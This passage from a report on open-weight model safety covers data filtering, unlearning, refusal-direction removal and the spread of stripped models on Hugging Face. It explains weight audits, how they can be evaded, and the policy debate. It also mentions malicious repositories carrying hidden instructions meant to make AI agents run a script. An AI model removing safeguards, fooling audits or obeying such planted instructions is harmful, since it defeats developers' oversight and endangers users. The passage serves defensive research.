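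Training-free edits might also recover knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, and someone then rounds all the weights to one decimal place to save memory. Both values become 0.3, so the rounding erases the change. Merging could weaken unlearning too. Averaging an unlearned checkpoint with a related one that kept the knowledge would halve the change that unlearning made, though an attacker with the second checkpoint might simply use that. Whether either edit brings back usable answers depends on how large the changes are and which weights they affect. Rounding a filtered model can't restore the knowledge, because its weights never held it.

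Developers can also suppress knowledge while the model is still learning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the filtered documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a model with a billion weights then had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

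| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20, while RMU after training multiplied it by only 1.5. But even 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies also measured recovery differently. This one measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which it may learn to do largely by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. Consistent with this, after the suppressed model had matched the unfiltered model's predictions, it was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

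With enough of the right data, an attacker can recover the ability completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard the withheld data are to obtain.

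### Where filtering fits

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and is less suited to general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the safety-pretraining project behind SafeLM, whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model needs no rare knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request, so removing examples of such behaviour doesn't remove the ability.

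Filtering out one subject can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi trained a billion-weight model with document filtering alone, targeting medicine. Its loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that more precise filtering, which blanks out words and phrases instead of removing whole documents, did less harm to biology for the same effect on medicine. Both studies used small models, so they don't show how well such a filter would work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

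In cybersecurity, the harmful and useful skills are often the same. A programmer has to understand SQL injection to prevent it. The safe and flawed programs that Carleo and colleagues used differ only in how they build a database query. A filter that removed every explanation of the flaw would also remove the advice on avoiding it. Even then, a capable model might work out the flaw from ordinary lessons on databases, and removing those too would make the model a poor programming assistant.

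## What can be done about edited copies after release?

More than a thousand accounts have published copies of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In May, the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that over 6,000 models on the site had been made by direction removal, compared with about 600 in 2024.

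### What the counts and tags show

Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a trained classifier to search more than 700,000 models and found 11,598 without safeguards by March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched by keyword and used a language model to sort the results, which nobody checked by hand. It found 3,471 original edited models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run on ordinary computers. So a count of pages on the site can be several times the number of separate edits.

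The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a late-2025 tool reduced the job to one command. The number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

A tag doesn't show how someone edited the model or whether the edit worked. 10a Labs found no sign of the method in the information accompanying 21% of the originals. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) found that 14 of the 71 public edited checkpoints it processed still refused harmful requests. Most edited models do comply, though. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the unmodified models. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse found almost no guardrails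 left on models edited by direction removal.

### What the main hosting site forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content that is designed to damage or gain unauthorised access to systems, or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily break this rule, because the prohibition depends on what a model is designed for.

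In early October 2026, the site took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other edited models from the same uploader, and models that other people advertised for cyberattacks. The company didn't answer questions about why it treated them differently. Another clause lets it moderate models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't define the criteria. The site can also warn that a model is not for all audiences, but only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* carried that warning.

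Taking down an original often achieves little because other people have already repackaged it, 2.4 times on average. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs argues that acting against a few repackagers would affect supply more than acting against the people who edit models. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its models. The platform can't remove copies on other sites or on people's own machines.

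In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five repositories with malicious files, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five advertised removed safeguards, so people looking for edited models may also get malicious files. On 29 November, one of the files was still available from another registry, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its hash without downloading the model.

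### Comparing a copy with the official release

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If a publisher lists the hashes of its official files, anyone can check whether a download is identical. But rounding the weights or converting the file to another format also changes the hash, as Messenger points out, and the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted were made this way. So a mismatch doesn't show that anyone altered the safeguards.

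An auditor who has the original weights can learn more by subtracting them from the copy's. If someone removed a direction *r* from a matrix *W*, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W' - W = -\alpha\, r\,(r^\top W)$$

where α is the strength of the edit. Every column of Δ*W* is a multiple of *r*. Take the earlier example with *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a matrix with the columns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 1). With α = 1, the columns change by (−1.32, −1.76, 0) and (−0.72, −0.96, 0), which both lie along *r*. Ordinary training of all the weights usually changes a matrix in many directions at once.

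One way to measure this is the share of the change that lies along its strongest direction:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

The σs are the singular values of Δ*W*, largest first. This measure is the reciprocal of the stable rank that Labunets used, so it is 1 if the whole change lies along one direction and falls as the change spreads over more directions.

A high *E*₁ does not prove tampering, because many people fine-tune by training a small set of added weights, which also confines the change to a few directions. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents both a training-free attack and an audit, therefore looks for two further signs. The first is that a layer's attention and MLP matrices change along the same direction, as they usually do in direction removal. The second is that the change subtracts what the original matrix wrote along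 that direction, which fine-tuning has no particular reason to do. In the example, the original matrix writes (2.2, 1.2) along *r*, and the edit changes this by (−2.2, −1.2), or by (−3.3, −1.8) with α = 1.5. Both changes point exactly opposite to the original, so the second sign appears at any strength of edit. In fine-tuned models, the change is nearly at right angles to the original.

Some editing tools rescale the weights afterwards, which spreads the change over more directions. To catch these edits, the audit also checks whether the edited matrix has lost nearly all its output along some direction in which the original had output. The audit examines five layers from the middle of the model, takes the median score, and runs in less than 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

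Huang and colleagues tested it on 44 public checkpoints, including 23 edited by direction removal and 21 harmless variants. The table shows how many edited copies each check could catch without flagging any harmless variants.

| Check | Edited copies caught (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Total size of the change | 1 |
| Concentration of the change within single matrices | 17 |
| Near-zero output along some direction, without comparing the original | 0 |
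| Combined audit | 23 |

The audit's perfect score depends on a narrow margin for one edited copy. No harmless copy scored above 0.03 and 22 edited copies scored at least 0.88, but the remaining edited copy scored only 0.09. Its maker had changed several directions. With only one such example, it is hard to say how often the audit would miss others like it.

Hurtado combines *E*₁ with a measure of the model's activity. The auditor measures the gap in activity between harmful and harmless prompts along the original's refusal direction, first in the original and then in the copy. If the gap is 4 in the original and 0.4 in the copy, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that someone has removed refusal. Each measure helps compensate for the other's weakness. The activity ratio can miss edits to several directions, while *E*₁ also reacts to changes unrelated to removing refusals. *E*₁ reached 1.0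 for a model trained to refuse *more*, so it could wrongly flag a developer's own hardened version.

In a test on 57 edited and 37 harmless checkpoints, an edited one scored higher than a harmless one 95% of the time. With the threshold set on other model families, the combined check caught 90% of the edited copies and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. On a large site where 50 of every 1,000 uploads were edited, it would flag about 45 of those and 105 harmless ones, so only about 30% of flags would be correct. Hurtado reasonably recommends reviewing flagged uploads by hand instead of rejecting them automatically.

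Both audits depend on a genuine original. If an uploader names another edited copy as the original, the difference shrinks or vanishes and the uploaded copy looks clean. The publisher therefore has to identify the original, for example with a signed hash. Even then, a determined attacker can disguise an edit. Hurtado trained one small model to pass the check while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts.

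An auditor needs a different check for fine-tuning attacks. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes one that also works from weights alone and almost perfectly separates models trained to comply from models trained to refuse. It examines the matrices that produce attention's queries and values, which direction removal leaves unchanged because they only read from the residual stream. This check should therefore not detect direction removal, so a hosting site would have to run both kinds.

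### When no clean original exists

If the publisher has withdrawn the original, or nobody knows which model a copy came from, comparing the copy with a closely related model may be enough. When Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 model with its base model instead of the instruction-trained original, *E*₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to flag the edited model.

Without a related model for comparison, the auditor can examine only the copy itself. Messenger's scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of three safety concepts and measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups. A separation above 3.5 counts as intact, and one below 2 counts as a sign that the model has had no safety training. The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly when the thresholds for each model were set using the others.

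The scan measures whether a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which is not quite the same as whether it refuses the harmful ones or whether someone has edited it. An edited Gemma model passed with a score of 4.54 because the edit had turned the refusal direction without bringing the two groups of requests closer together. A fine-tuned Llama also passed, with a score of 5.45, though it complied with 97% of harmful prompts. The scan flagged an official Mistral release that nobody had tampered with, which scored 1.39 and complied with 95%. On Hurtado's larger collection, the scan caught only 35% of the edited copies.

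That leaves testing how the copy behaves. An auditor should use prompts on many subjects, because an edit can remove refusals on one subject and leave the rest. One of the models that Huang and colleagues edited in this way still refused 99% of harmful requests of other kinds. A company can use behavioural tests to determine whether a copy is fit for its purpose, but not to establish where the copy came from.

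### What a publisher can decide before release

Audits come too late for a publisher to recall the weights, so its main decisions come before release. The least burdensome precaution is to remove the model's refusals in private and measure what it can then do, since refusal rates alone are a poor guide to what an edited copy will be capable of. Outside researchers lose nothing from this testing unless the publisher decides not to release the model because of the results.

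Huang and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for developers, which measures whether further refusal directions can be separated from ordinary activity after the first is removed. It labelled one of five models vulnerable and the other four resistant. "Resistant" is misleading, because one of the four, GLM-5.3-Flash, lost most of its refusals when Shi and colleagues removed a single direction.

A publisher can also release a model in stages, first through its own servers and later as weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards before the weights are public. The delay holds back researchers who need to see inside the model, because an ordinary chat service does not let them record a residual stream or test a weight edit. Casper and colleagues point out that publishing DeepSeek-R1's weights allowed independent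 safety research on a model close to the frontier. Giving selected researchers early access to the weights would let some of this work start sooner but add the risk of a leak.

If a developer withholds undefended checkpoints to protect a defence, outsiders can't measure what the defence changed or check the developer's claims about it. Withholding the base model as well adds less protection and hinders more legitimate work. Much of what is known about safety training comes from comparing base and aligned models, including the finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. People who adapt models to other languages also often start from the base model, as *Chat Vector* did for Chinese.

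### What rules and official guidance ask

The main official documents of 2025 contain little about weight edits in particular. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It calls for safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Its suggested measures include filtering training data and holding back the weights at first. Direction removal would fit the phrase "adversarial pressure", but the code sets no test that a model must pass.

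The person who edits a model may have no such duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider if the change uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold is only indicative, but a training-free edit uses almost no computing and falls far below it. Other laws may still apply to what people do with the edited model.

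California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its provision on securing model weights applies to unreleased weights. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and doesn't recommend making them tamper-resistant.

### Legitimate uses of edited models

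A ban on edited models would also affect people with good reasons to use them. Security testers need working examples of attacks, such as the flawed programs that Carleo and colleagues got from edited models, and defenders have to analyse malicious code. When an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used AI to detect and study the attack (Gil, 2026, *Hugging Face*). Requests for this kind of help can look much like those that models are trained to refuse.

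Edited copies are also useful for research on over-refusal. If a model refuses a harmless question, its edited copy shows whether the model could have answered and what it would have said. Several defences train models against simulated direction removal, and both audits described above needed public edited models to test.

It is unclear how common such uses are. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and 16% were cybersecurity tools, which could help attackers or defenders. The developer of a popular editing tool says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's article. However, the developer is not a neutral source. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity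 expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, who studies ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, because nobody controls a model once it is released.

The dispute is partly about editing models and partly about hosting the edited copies. Woodward similarly distinguishes criminals who strip a model on their own from a site that supplies stripped models to everyone. Researchers and skilled criminals can usually remove a refusal direction in minutes and don't need a public site of finished copies, so a takedown mainly affects people who would not or could not make the edit themselves. The one-command tool has made that group smaller, which reduces the effect of any takedown. Arditi, whose work established the method, favours a middle ground between models that the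 developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions left, and wants research on ways to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.
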